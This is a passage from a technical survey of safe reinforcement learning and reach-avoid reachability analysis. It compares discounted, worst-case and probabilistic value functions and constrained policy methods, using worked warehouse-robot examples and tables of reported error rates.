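| γ | Farthest state counted as reachable | Updates to cut an error from 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 steps | 21 |
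| 0.9 | 3 steps | 44 |
| 0.99 | 13 steps | 460 |
| 0.999 | 43 steps | 4,600 |
| 0.9999 | 140 steps | 46,000 |

At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, but the agent classifies only the nearest 13 states as reachable. Extending this range about tenfold requires making 1 − γ 100 times smaller. Values along the chain settle faster than the last column suggests, because the correct values spread back from the target one state per update. However, an error in the value guessed at the charger does shrink as slowly as that column suggests.

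The choice of ℓ also affects which states are recognised. ℓ must have the right sign in each state, but the designer can choose its size outside the target. If ℓ is 1 everywhere outside the target instead of growing with distance, V at n steps is 1 − 2γⁿ, and at γ = 0.99 the farthest recognised state is 68 steps away instead of 13. However, ℓ then no longer measures how close a failed run came to the bay.

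Hsu and colleagues raise γ during training. They start at 0.8, where values settle quickly, and halve 1 − γ after every twentieth of the training, capping γ at 0.999999. Each stage starts from the previous answer, which is already roughly right. They tested this schedule on the point that moves steadily upwards between obstacles. With a table of 81 × 241 cells, the computed set began close around the target and grew towards the true set without going beyond it. With a neural network, the set also grew, but it had errors near the boundary.

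For the table, they prove that Q-learning with this equation converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every cell. (The update rule printed with this result takes a maximum over the next actions, but the equation requires a minimum.)

Discounting also breaks the tie between waiting and moving. In the chain with γ = 0.9, V falls from −0.52 two steps away to −0.80 one step away, whereas without discounting both are −1.

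### Discounting without changing the sign

Another way to discount is to multiply a future margin by γ for each step of delay, without averaging in the current one. Akametalu and colleagues considered this and rejected it. Discounting shrinks a positive future margin, and the minimum over time will then fall on that margin only because it comes later. At γ = 0.99, being 5 m from the bay after 200 steps counts as 0.67, which is better than being 1 m from it now.

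They instead subtract the largest possible margin L from ℓ before discounting and add it back afterwards. Every discounted number is then zero or negative, so delay can only make it worse. The update is a contraction, but no single threshold on its solution gives the exact reachable set. A state with a value of 0 or less certainly belongs to the set. If every run makes its closest approach within τ steps, a state with a value above L(1 − γ^τ) certainly doesn't. With L = 10, γ = 0.99 and τ = 30, a value between 0 and 2.6 doesn't determine whether the state belongs.

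Later work accepts that margins shrink and relies only on the sign, which multiplication by a positive number cannot change. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, from July 2026, develops this for the task of reaching a target. In its simplest one-step form, the update is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ × min over a of V(s′) }

The full operator also checks the margin ℓ between updates. In the experiments, each update covers 0.1 seconds of motion and checks ℓ every 0.01 seconds. The update is a contraction because the next value appears only once, multiplied by γ. For any γ between 0 and 1, its solution is negative exactly where the agent can reach the target. The same argument works for avoiding a set, but the paper leaves combining the two to future work.

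Li and colleagues had already proved a similar result for reach-avoid problems, in continuous time and against a worst-case disturbance. With discrete steps and no disturbance, their value function satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), γ × min over a of V(s′) } }

In the three-state chain, the values are −1 in the target, −γ one step away and −γ² two steps away. All three are negative even at γ = 0.1, whereas in the averaged version the value one step away is negative only when γ is above 0.5, and the value two steps away only when γ is above 0.78.

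The drawback is that the values shrink with distance from the goal. At γ = 0.95, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of −0.006. At the charger, the equation becomes V = γV, so V is 0. V is also 0 in any state from which the robot can stay safe for ever but cannot reach the bay, and it is positive in any state from which a crash is unavoidable. The test for success therefore has to be V < 0, because V ≤ 0 would also include states from which the robot can stay safe but cannot deliver its parcel.

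Numerical error makes this test unreliable. Suppose a network's values can be wrong by up to 0.01. At γ = 0.95, the charger's value may come out as −0.01, the same as the true value of a state about 90 steps from the target. Requiring V < −0.01 removes the false success at the charger, but it also excludes reachable states more than about 90 steps away, so the set is too small again. Under the averaged equation, the charger has a value of 5, so an error of 0.01 there doesn't matter.

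The starting guess can also cause trouble. If the first guess at the charger is −1, the updates give −γ, −γ² and so on. These approach 0, as the contraction guarantees, but stay negative after any finite number of updates, so the charger still passes the test. Starting from max{ℓ, h} avoids this when the updates are exact.

Choosing γ very close to 1 slows the shrinkage but also slows convergence. A smooth solution may also require strong discounting. Li and colleagues prove that V changes at a limited rate between neighbouring states if the discount rate is higher than the rate at which the dynamics can separate nearby paths. If paths can separate at a rate of 1 per second, a discount rate just above that reduces the value of a state 10 seconds from the goal to less than 0.00005 of the target's margin. For reaching alone, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* shows that V is still continuous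 with weaker discounting, though it may change very steeply.

The experiments so far are small. The July 2026 paper has two. The first uses a cart-like system that can eventually reach its target from every state, so it can't test whether the method finds the right boundary. The second uses a car that must avoid a disc, and the trained network's boundary closely matches a standard solver's. The training used exact simulations of known dynamics, and the paper contains no proof that training a network on this update converges. Li and colleagues tested their value function on a car with three state variables, using a numerical solver and no learning.

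### How often learned values are wrong

Hsu and colleagues proved that their exact solution never classifies a failing state as a success. They then measured how often a trained network makes this error by running the learned policy from many starting states and comparing each outcome with the sign of the network's value.

In the first two tests, a car drives at constant speed and can only steer. It must reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. In the third, a lunar lander must reach a target region without touching the ground or the edges of the screen. The fourth is a pursuit game in which an attacking car must reach a circle before a defending car catches it.

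| Task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

Hsu and colleagues don't state the denominators for these rates, which they take from a table of predicted against actual outcomes. In such a table, the false-success rate normally means the share of failing states that the network labels as successes. If that is the meaning here, the network mislabels about one in five failing states for the lander and nearly one in four in the pursuit game.

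In all four tests false successes are more common than false failures, although the theorem allows only false failures. This is partly because the theorem guarantees that some policy succeeds from every state with a negative V, while the tests check whether the learned policy does. If the car could have reached the inner circle but steered badly, the result counts as a false success even though the value had the right sign.

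The rest comes from errors in the values. The theorem's margin of caution is small when γ is close to 1, and in these experiments γ was 0.9999 or higher by the end of training, so a small error near the boundary can easily change the sign.

Choosing the best action makes such errors more likely to be optimistic. Suppose four actions all lead to states with a true value of 0.1, and each estimate is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. The lowest of the four estimates is then negative with probability 15/16, in which case the current state wrongly counts as a success. Hsu and colleagues use one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

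A false success can then spread to earlier states. Suppose a long path with ℓ = 5 leads to a state that wrongly has the value −0.1. At γ = 0.9, the state just before it gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.41, so the error goes no further. At γ = 0.9999, that state gets −0.0995, and V is negative for nearly 200 steps back along the path. Raising γ removes the caution that the theorem describes, and therefore most of the protection against the network's errors.

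A small training error doesn't guarantee accurate values either. Akametalu and colleagues state that, for a contraction, the distance to the correct solution is at most the change that one more update would make, divided by 1 − γ. If that update would change no value by more than 0.001, the error is at most 0.01 at γ = 0.9, but the bound rises to 10 at γ = 0.9999.

Simulating the learned policy from a state shows whether the policy succeeds from there, as long as the simulator is accurate. Some safety shields rely on such simulations. But in the pursuit game, the result also depends on the opponent. Hsu and colleagues took starting states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender, and searched through 59,049 fixed sequences of defensive moves for each. In 33 per cent of these states, at least one sequence stopped the attacker. An attacker that succeeds in simulation can therefore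 still fail from the same state against a better defender, so the 23.3 per cent in the table probably understates the risk.

### When the outcome is random

All the equations so far, apart from the pursuit game, assume that an action has only one possible result. Ganai and colleagues classify the methods of Fisac and of Hsu and colleagues as deterministic. When wheels slip, the same action can lead to different next states, and the equation for V has to combine their values.

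Averaging V over the next states doesn't work. If half of them have V = −1 and the other half have V = 0.5, the average is −0.25, which indicates success even though the robot fails half the time. The margins measure how far a run is from failing or succeeding, so a large margin of success in one run can cancel a narrow failure in another.

A worst-case method takes the highest next value that any disturbance could cause:

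V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), min over a of max over d of V(s′) } }

where d ranges over all disturbances within a known limit. A negative value then means that the robot succeeds whatever the disturbance does.

An example that Fontanari and colleagues take from earlier work shows how strict this is. A single number x changes at each step according to

x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d)

where u is the control, between −1 and 1, and d is random noise, between −4 and 4. The target is the range from −2 to −1, and anything at or below −2 is unsafe. At x = −0.9, with full control towards the target, x moves by −0.019 per step on average. But a disturbance of 4 at every step would push it the other way by 0.021. The worst-case set therefore contains no state outside the target. In fact the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so it exceeds 2 in size on only about one step in twenty,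 and never stays near 4 for long. The success probability is high over a much larger range of starting points.

The method that Fontanari and colleagues published in October 2026 learns this probability directly. For a fixed policy π, it estimates the reach-avoid probability w^π(s) by temporal differences, which means that it corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next state. After an observed step from s to s′, it uses the earlier equation for w, with the current estimate w(s′) in place of the average over next states. The target is therefore 0 in U, 1 in T and w(s′) everywhere else, and the update is

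w(s) ← w(s) + η × (target − w(s))

In cell 2 of the aisle beside the stairwell, "forward" reaches the bay with probability 0.8 and leaves the robot in place with probability 0.15, so the targets there average 0.8 + 0.15w. If w is 0.5, they average 0.875, so w tends to rise until it reaches 0.941, the correct probability.

When a neural network represents w, the method reduces the squared difference between w(s) and the target over stored steps, and computes w(s′) from a slowly changing copy of the network. It doesn't need transition probabilities, a limit on the size of the noise or margin functions, because it only has to check whether a state is in T or U.

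The update has no discount factor, so its solution is an actual probability, but for the same reason the update is not a contraction in general. The method therefore depends on the assumption that every run eventually enters T or U. If the robot could instead park at a charger forever, a wrong estimate for that state would never change. A time limit on training runs doesn't solve this, because the method treats the end of an unfinished run as a pause in data collection, not as a failure.

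Learning w can fail when the information from the boundaries is incomplete, as their test without a target set shows. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had only to avoid falling for 500 steps. States in U had a training target of 0, and every other state had w(s′) as its training target, so setting w to 0 everywhere satisfies the equations. The trained network came close to this solution. At a threshold of 0.99 it labelled every state as failing, which was wrong for 23.6 per cent of the states tested. Adding a target set with the value 1 rules out the zero solution.

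### Learned probabilities against worst-case sets

Fontanari and colleagues compared their method with Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning, a recent worst-case method that trains a network to choose the disturbance. They used two simulated tasks, each with 12 state variables. In the first, a drone has to overtake another drone safely and reach a gate first, without knowing the other drone's exact acceleration. In the second, Hopper has to reach a mark at 50 m without falling while random disturbances change its speed. Both methods evaluated the same policy in each task.

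To find the correct labels, they ran the policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states. A state counted as successful if its success probability was at least 0.99. They set aside the states, under 4.5 per cent, where the runs left it unclear whether the probability reached that threshold.

In the drone race, the probability method made far fewer false-success errors than the worst-case method at their standard thresholds, and moderately fewer false-failure errors. A stricter threshold could reduce the worst-case method's false successes to a similar level, but it raised false failures above 6 per cent. For Hopper, the worst-case method's median false-success rate was about 4 percentage points higher, although the two methods' best runs were close. The probability method made almost no false-failure errors there. These rates appear to be shares of all states tested, so they are not comparable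 with those Hsu and colleagues report.

The worst-case method's false failures are partly due to how the test defines success. The test counts a state with a success probability of 0.995 as a success, but a worst-case method should reject that state if any permitted disturbance can cause a failure. The false successes are more surprising, because a policy that succeeds against every permitted disturbance also succeeds with probability 1 when the disturbances are random. An exact worst-case set would therefore contain no false successes. Fontanari and colleagues suggest that in the Hopper task the network had not learned the worst disturbance. The exhaustive search in the pursuit game revealed a similar weakness, since a suboptimal defender makes the attacker look safer than it is.

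The probability method was more accurate but took longer to compute. It needed 2.8 hours in the drone race, compared with 53 minutes for the worst-case method, and 8.5 hours for Hopper, compared with 6 minutes. Running the worst-case method for longer on Hopper did not improve its results. Fontanari and colleagues attribute most of their method's computing time to its large dataset and expect that a smaller one might be enough.

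A learned probability still needs to be very accurate near the threshold. If the network predicts 0.99 where the correct value is 0.98, the error is 0.01, but the robot fails twice as often as predicted. The squared error is the same when the network predicts 0.51 where the correct value is 0.50, so training gives no extra weight to the states that determine whether the robot meets its requirement.

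The probability is also specific to the policy π. A state where w^π is 0.6 may still be in X_p for p = 0.95, because another policy may do better from there. Fontanari and colleagues plan to extend the method so that it improves the policy while learning the probability. For now, when a robot uses w^π to decide where it can pursue reward, the probability holds only if the robot switches to π and follows it from then on.

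## Optimising reward inside the region where success is possible

An agent can use an estimate of where success is still possible to choose what to optimise. Where success is possible, the agent maximises reward among the policies that keep success possible. Elsewhere, it ignores reward and tries to return to a better state, or at least to limit the damage.

The methods below train a single policy whose objective depends on the state, rather than switching between separate policies for reward and safety. They estimate the region where success is possible during the same training. The main difference between them is that some define success as staying out of the unsafe set, while others also require the agent to reach the goal.

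### Reward inside the safe set

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study deterministic environments in which the agent must never enter the unsafe set U. Let V_h^π(s) be the highest value of h on the run from s under policy π. Their feasible set F is the safe set that Hsu and colleagues define. With V^π again standing for discounted return, the problem is

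maximise the average over starting states of: V^π(s) if s is in F, and −V_h^π(s) if it is not

subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 at every starting state in F

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s towards a pedestrian walkway and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 m to stop. At 3 m from the walkway it is in F, and it can keep its speed and earn reward for another metre. At 2 m it has to brake. If it is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 1 m away, it has left F and can only minimise how far it intrudes. A policy trained for safety alone would already brake at 3 m, because it always minimises h.

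The algorithm trains a reward critic for V^π and a safety critic for V_h^π. The safety critic uses

V_h^π(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h^π(s′) }

This is the discounted safety update from the previous section without the minimum over actions. It measures how safe the current policy is rather than the safest alternative, so the policy can pursue reward wherever safety allows.

The agent doesn't know F in advance. Yu and colleagues get round this with a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, which a neural network represents. The policy minimises, and the multiplier maximises, the average of

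−V^π(s) + λ(s) V_h^π(s)

In a state where the policy can satisfy the constraint, λ(s) can settle at a finite value. Where no policy can satisfy it, V_h^π(s) stays positive and λ(s) rises to a cap. The reward term is then negligible by comparison, so the policy minimises the violation there. Yu and colleagues prove that the result approaches the solution of the original problem as the cap goes to infinity, assuming both problems have a unique solution.

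They also prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't cover the continuous tasks in their experiments. In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitude band. The algorithm followed the circle where it lay inside the band and ended training with no violations. An ordinary Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty both earned more reward by leaving the band. A method with a hand-designed safety function stayed inside the band but only flew horizontally, because the function classified almost any vertical speed as unsafe.

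The final policy was safe, but Yu and colleagues report more violations early in training because the agent has to explore the edge of F to find it.

The result also depends on where training runs start. If the starting states include all of F, every policy that satisfies the constraint is safe from all of F. But a network may learn little about starting states that training rarely samples. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty for avoidance alone, without a reward. In a deterministic environment, one safe run proves that its start is feasible, but a crash may only show that the policy is still bad. The paper's classifier therefore gives extra weight to proven successes. The algorithm starts more runs where no run has yet succeeded, and where the policy used to succeed but now does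 badly. On difficult starting conditions, the resulting policies covered over 50 per cent more than those of the best existing method.

### Leaving the unsafe set again

Minimising the worst violation can leave a robot stuck. Suppose the walkway is 4 m wide, h is the robot's distance from the walkway's nearer edge, and the robot that started braking too late stops 1 m inside. V_h^π is then 1 whether the robot stays for ever or backs out, so minimising it does not favour leaving. If something blocks the way back, the robot can leave only by crossing, which raises V_h^π to 2, so the policy that minimises V_h^π keeps the robot among the pedestrians.

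Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RESPO, replaces the worst violation with C^π, the discounted sum of violations. If the violation at each step is the robot's depth inside the walkway in metres, staying 1 m inside forever gives a sum of 10 at γ = 0.9. Crossing through depths of 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m gives about 6, so the robot leaves. At γ = 0.5, staying gives 2 and crossing gives about 2.5, so the robot stays. Ganai and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments the best policy returns to the feasible set whenever it can, provided γ is close enough to 1.

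RESPO also handles random environments, in which a state is rarely certain to be safe or unsafe. It uses φ^π(s), the probability that a run from s under π ever enters U. If φ⋆ is this probability for the policy with the lowest C^π, the objective is

maximise the average over starting states of (1 − φ⋆(s)) V^π(s) − φ⋆(s) C^π(s)

The constraint C^π(s) = 0 applies with probability 1 − φ⋆(s). In a state with a 20 per cent unavoidable risk, reward therefore has a weight of 0.8 and damage a weight of 0.2.

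A network p(s) estimates φ⋆(s) with the update

p(s) = 1 if s is in U, and γ p(s′) otherwise

The discount makes the update a contraction, but it also makes p too low. A violation that is certain to happen in 100 steps gives p = 0.37 at γ = 0.99, so the objective still gives reward a weight of 0.63. The policy then minimises, and a single multiplier λ maximises, the average of

(1 − p(s)) [ −V^π(s) + λ C^π(s) ] + p(s) C^π(s)

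Because C^π is never negative, it can push λ up but never down, so the speed at which p learns matters. In Ganai and colleagues' experiments, when p learned too slowly, λ could grow very large and the agent earned little reward. When p learned too fast, it tracked the risk of the current, still imperfect policy, and the agent became too cautious. They prove convergence to a locally optimal policy when p learns more slowly than the policy and faster than λ, again for finitely many states and actions.

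The experiments support both changes. Keeping p but going back to the worst violation gave high costs. Dropping p and requiring a total cost of zero from an ordinary Lagrangian method gave rewards close to zero. In a task where a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, the method of Yu and colleagues earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations.

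However, RESPO would never deliver the parcel by either route to the bay. The safest policy is to stay on the charger, so φ⋆ is 0 at the start and the constraint requires a cost of exactly 0. Both routes carry some risk, so both violate the constraint.

A less strict method from October 2026 allows some cost. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, train a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and turns it into an action by removing the noise in steps. Such a policy can represent several separate good actions, such as passing a shelf on the left or on the right, where a single bell curve would put its peak in between. They learn a value p of the same discounted form as RESPO's, but for the agent's own behaviour instead of the safest policy, and subtract it from the reward:

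new reward = r − βλ p(s′)

β is fixed, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ in the usual way to keep the cost of an episode within a budget. To improve the policy, the algorithm samples several actions in each state, scores them with the reward critic, and trains the network to produce the high-scoring ones more often.

p depends only on the first violation, but the agent pays the penalty at every step, so repeated violations still count. At a discount of 0.9 for p and 0.99 for reward, Simsir and colleagues' bounds put the accumulated penalty between 1 and 11 times the discounted number of later unsafe steps. That ties the penalty to the cost only loosely. They say plainly that p is a training signal, not a safety certificate. A value of 0.35 could mean a 35 per cent chance of an immediate violation or a certain one in ten steps.

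Simsir and colleagues tested their method on ten simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. It had both the highest return and the lowest cost on two tasks, and the highest return on two others. Existing methods offered better trade-offs on two of the six tasks with speed limits. The method's returns depended heavily on where the penalty was applied. When it was applied directly to the scores of the sampled actions, returns collapsed in both navigation tasks tested, and recovered only partly in one of them.

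### Adding a cost budget to the state

A robot that stays still satisfies all the constraints described so far. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) adds the requirement that the robot reach the target set T. Its method, RC-PPO, seeks to minimise the total cost of reaching T without first entering U. The cost is undiscounted and stops accumulating once the robot arrives. As in the work of Yu and colleagues, the environment is deterministic.

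They add two numbers to the robot's physical state x. The flag y is −1 until the robot enters U and 1 from then on. The remaining budget z starts at some value z₀ and falls by the cost of each step:

x′ = f(x, a)

y′ = 1 if x′ is in U, and y otherwise

z′ = z − c(x, a)

They then define a new target margin, with K a positive constant:

ℓ̂(x, y, z) = max{ ℓ(x), K y, −z }

This maximum is at or below 0 only if all three terms are. So and colleagues' theorem follows directly: the robot enters the new target at step t if and only if it is in T at step t, has not entered U, and has spent no more than z₀. Avoidance is no longer a separate condition, and the value function needs only a minimum:

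V(x, y, z) = min{ ℓ̂(x, y, z), V(x′, y′, z′) }

The lowest possible cost from x is then the smallest z₀ for which some policy makes V at or below 0.

Suppose one route crosses the pedestrian walkway and uses 10 units of battery, a slow route round the shelves uses 25 and a fast one uses 40. With a budget of 10, the robot can reach the bay by crossing the walkway, but it arrives with y = 1 and fails. With 20, it has no safe route. With 25, it arrives on the slow route with z = 0 and succeeds. Any budget above a sufficient one is also sufficient, so the agent can find the smallest sufficient budget by repeatedly halving the search range. If it starts between 0 and 100, it tries 50 (enough), 25 (enough), 12.5 (too little), 18.75 (too little) and so on, approaching 25.

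Training has two phases. In the first, each run starts with a random budget, so the network learns a policy and a value for every budget at once. It learns with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In the second phase, So and colleagues make the policy deterministic, retrain the value function for it, and search for the smallest sufficient budget from each state.

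They learn V with the averaged discounting from the previous section, which can make a successful run look like a failure. They prove that this doesn't happen if every success has a margin of at least some ε and γ is close enough to 1, and they set ℓ to −300 in the target to create such a margin. Setting ℓ this low doesn't help a run that arrives with its budget just used up, because −z is then 0, which makes ℓ̂ 0 no matter how negative ℓ is. So even with exact values, the search can settle on a slightly larger budget than the robot needs.

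In simulated tasks, RC-PPO reached the target about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57 per cent lower cost. A pendulum with a weak motor swung back and forth many times to build energy, which took longer but used much less effort than forcing it upright. A quadrotor in a city first flew with the wind and arrived sooner and at lower cost.

So and colleagues argue that a constrained MDP can't produce the same result, and give an example with two equally likely starts, A and B:

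| Start | Option | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nearer goal | 10 | 10 |
| A | farther goal | 20 | 20 |
| B | only goal | 30 | 20 |
| B | give up | 0 | 0 |

The cheapest way to reach a goal from both starts is to take the nearer goal from A and the only goal from B. If the agent maximises reward minus w times cost, it chooses the nearer goal only when w is above 1, but it sets off from B only when w is below 2/3. No single w does both. A limit of 20 on the average cost fails too, because the agent can take the farther goal from A, set off from B two times in three, and earn 16.7 instead of 15. (The paper prints 23.33, which leaves out the probability of starting in B.)

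The example relies on one goal having twice the reward of another. If every goal had a reward of 20, any positive w below 2/3 would produce the right policy. In a deterministic problem without discounting, a large enough equal bonus for every goal works. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the example. In them, So and colleagues trained ordinary PPO with goal rewards from 2 to 20,000 and many combinations of other weights, and RC-PPO beat the best trade-offs from the whole search.

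The theorem doesn't extend to random environments. A budget that is enough on one run may be too small on the next, and on the two routes to the bay no budget guarantees success, because either route can end in a crash. In a limited test with noise in the pendulum's motor, RC-PPO still reached the target every time. However, its cost rose from 35 to 133, and its advantage over the reliable method with the next lowest cost fell from 62 to 12 per cent.

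### Building other conditions into the target

RC-PPO also doesn't distinguish between ways of failing. If the robot can't reach the bay, the value may be the same whether it parks or drives down the stairs. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines a broader task that can make this distinction. The system must either reach the target by a deadline or be in a second set of acceptable final states at the deadline, and it must avoid the unsafe set until it does either. If every state is an acceptable final state, the system only has to arrive safely or stay safe until the deadline. Parking then counts as success, so this version only suits a robot that may decline a delivery.

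Dual-objective formulations, such as the one for safe arrival in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, apply a similar idea to tasks with two requirements that both depend on the best or worst moment of a run. For example, the robot may have to reach the bay and also stay out of the stairwell afterwards. Let A(s) be the lowest achievable maximum of h from s onwards. Replacing ℓ(s) with

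max{ ℓ(s), A(s) }

turns this into an ordinary reach-avoid problem. Entering the bay now counts only if the robot can still stay safe from there, so rolling in too fast to stop before the stairs is no longer a success. The agent learns A first and then solves the reach-avoid problem with the new margin.

Hirsch and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a second task that begins at the deadline of the first, assuming known dynamics and a worst-case disturbance. Their result doesn't involve learning. These formulations also don't include a discounted sum of rewards. A designer who cares about total battery use would have to add it as a budget, as in RC-PPO.

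### A lower bound on the probability of success

RAPCPO, the method that Pan and colleagues propose for minimising cost under a required reach-avoid probability, works in random environments and fixes the size of the margins. The function h is M in U and −M elsewhere, and ℓ is −M in T and positive elsewhere. For a policy π, the value function satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), γ E[ V(s′) ] } }

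where the average covers both the policy's actions and the random next states. Like the sign-preserving update in the previous section, this one multiplies only the next value by γ, so it is a contraction. Averaging margins was dangerous there because one wide success could cancel a narrow failure. Here every arrival counts as −M and every crash as M, so before discounting they have the same weight.

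The main theorem states that wherever V(s) is negative,

w^π(s) ≥ −V(s)/M

where w^π(s) is the reach-avoid probability. Pan and colleagues derive it from an earlier result on certificates, but a direct proof is short. Let u = −V/M.

1. In T, u = 1. In U, u = −1. Since V is never below −M, u is never above 1.
2. In any other state, ℓ is positive. If V is negative, the minimum must have come from γ E[V(s′)], so u(s) = γ E[u(s′)].
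3. Let u⁺ equal u where u is positive and 0 elsewhere. Outside T and U, it follows that u⁺(s) ≤ γ E[u⁺(s′)].
4. Apply this inequality again at each new state until the run enters T or U. A run that enters T at step τ contributes γ^τ, and one that enters U contributes 0. Runs that are still going after n steps contribute at most γⁿ, which shrinks to 0.

Therefore −V(s)/M is at most the average of γ^τ, with failed runs counting as 0, and this average is at most w^π(s).

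The average in the last step is the discounted return for a reward of 1 at the target. The bound can therefore never be closer to the true probability than that return, and it has the same weakness. Suppose ℓ is at least M everywhere outside the target. The minimum then always comes from the second term, and at γ = 0.95 the two routes to the bay give

short route: 0.90 × 0.95⁵ − 0.10 × 0.95³ = 0.61

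long route: 0.99 × 0.95³⁰ − 0.01 × 0.95¹⁵ = 0.21

These are the scores from the earlier example with a failure penalty of 1. Both bounds are valid, but if the designer requires a probability of 0.5, they show only that the short route qualifies, even though the long route is far more reliable.

To correct this, Pan and colleagues divide by a compensation factor, the average discount over successful runs:

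φ(s) = E[ γ^τ | the run succeeds ]

For the long route φ is 0.95³⁰ = 0.215, and for the short one it is 0.95⁵ = 0.774.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| −V/M at γ = 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Divided by φ, γ = 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| −V/M at γ = 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Divided by φ, γ = 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The factor corrects the order at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.999, which Pan and colleagues used in their experiments, the order is correct without the factor, although φ would still fall to 0.37 over 1,000 steps.

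If V and φ were known exactly, the corrected value would be a certified lower bound on w^π(s). The proof shows that −V/M is at most the average of γ^τ with failures counting as 0, and this average equals φ(s) × w^π(s), so dividing by φ(s) can't take the estimate above w^π(s). But in practice a network has to learn φ from the runs that happen to succeed, and the division magnifies its errors. If it estimated φ for the long route as 0.15 instead of 0.215, the "probability" would be 1.39. These errors remove the guarantee, and the learned V has errors too. Pan and colleagues don't claim that the corrected value is a certified bound.

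Even with exact numbers, the estimate is cautious because, with ℓ at least M, a crash subtracts from the total instead of counting as 0. As γ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the probability of success minus the probability of a crash, which is 0.80 for the short route. A designer who asks for 0.80 would in effect be asking for a 0.90 probability of success. If ℓ is smaller, a crash can subtract less, so the real requirement also depends on how the designer scales ℓ.

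### Training on the estimate

RAPCPO trains a critic for V, a critic for the discounted cost and a network for φ. After each successful run, it trains φ at every state the robot visited, using γ raised to the number of steps left in the run as the target. It does not train φ on failed runs.

The algorithm treats a state as inside the region if

−V(s) / (M φ(s)) ≥ p

Outside the region, the policy update only improves V/φ. Inside, it computes one direction that lowers cost and another that improves the chance of success. If the two conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, then adds them. This update keeps raising the success probability even after it passes p, so the final policy usually exceeds the requirement.

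Pan and colleagues tested the method in simulation with p = 0.5. In the table, the PointGoal task (a robot that must reach a goal among hazards) and the FixedWing task (an aircraft) are deterministic. Hopper and HalfCheetah are legged robots with 10 per cent random noise in their actions. The "simple update" drops the margins and gives a signal only at the target. The costs are averages over safe runs.

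| Task | Reach rate, simple update | Reach rate, RAPCPO | Cost, RC-PPO | Cost, RAPCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 45% | 78% | 100.8 | 58.2 |
| FixedWing | 47% | 88% | 54.1 | 35.5 |
| Hopper | 32% | 94% | 63.8 | 42.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 44% | 80% | 66.4 | 40.3 |

The same kind of theorem supports the simple update, which also used the compensation factor, so the higher reach rates come from the denser signal that ℓ provides away from the target.

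With the same number of training iterations, RAPCPO reached the target on 78.5 per cent of PointGoal runs, compared with 62.3 per cent for RC-PPO, and on 88.7 per cent of FixedWing runs, compared with 74.0 per cent. Both tasks are deterministic, and RC-PPO's formulation is exact for deterministic tasks, so its lower rates must come from training. One likely reason is that RC-PPO must learn a policy for every budget, while RAPCPO learns only one. In their main comparisons, Pan and colleagues gave RC-PPO twice as many iterations, and RAPCPO still had lower costs.

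Some of the failures in PointGoal, where the policy's rate was 78.5 per cent, may have been unavoidable. In So and colleagues' version of the task, some runs start inside a hazard, where success is impossible. If Pan and colleagues kept that feature, no policy could reach 100 per cent.

In Hopper, they also varied p. At p = 0 the robot hardly moved, because standing still has the lowest cost. Any value from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high reach rate at moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply, while the reach rate barely improved. Over most of its range, p therefore worked more like a weight that has to be large enough to make the robot set off than like a setting for the success rate. A designer who needs a success probability of 0.95 would have to measure it on the finished policy.

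## What finite data can guarantee, and how finite models of continuous spaces help

The theorems in the previous section hold for exact values or in the limit of endless training. A designer who has a million samples wants to know how good the resulting policy is. Under a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, the learner's policy after N samples is within ε of the best possible one, with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

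### Why no number of samples is enough without a deadline

Learning algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the rewards after step 459 add less than 1 to a return that can reach 100. A learner that tolerates an error of that size can ignore the later steps, and within 459 steps a one-in-a-billion event hardly matters.

Without discounting or a deadline, such an event can determine whether an agent ever reaches its goal. Suppose a robot stands at a junction between two one-way corridors. Each ends at a closed gate with the loading bay behind it, and the robot can't turn back. In one warehouse, the left gate opens with probability q at each step and the right gate never opens. In another, the gates are swapped. The robot eventually reaches the loading bay with probability 1 if it waits at the gate that can open, and with probability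 0 otherwise.

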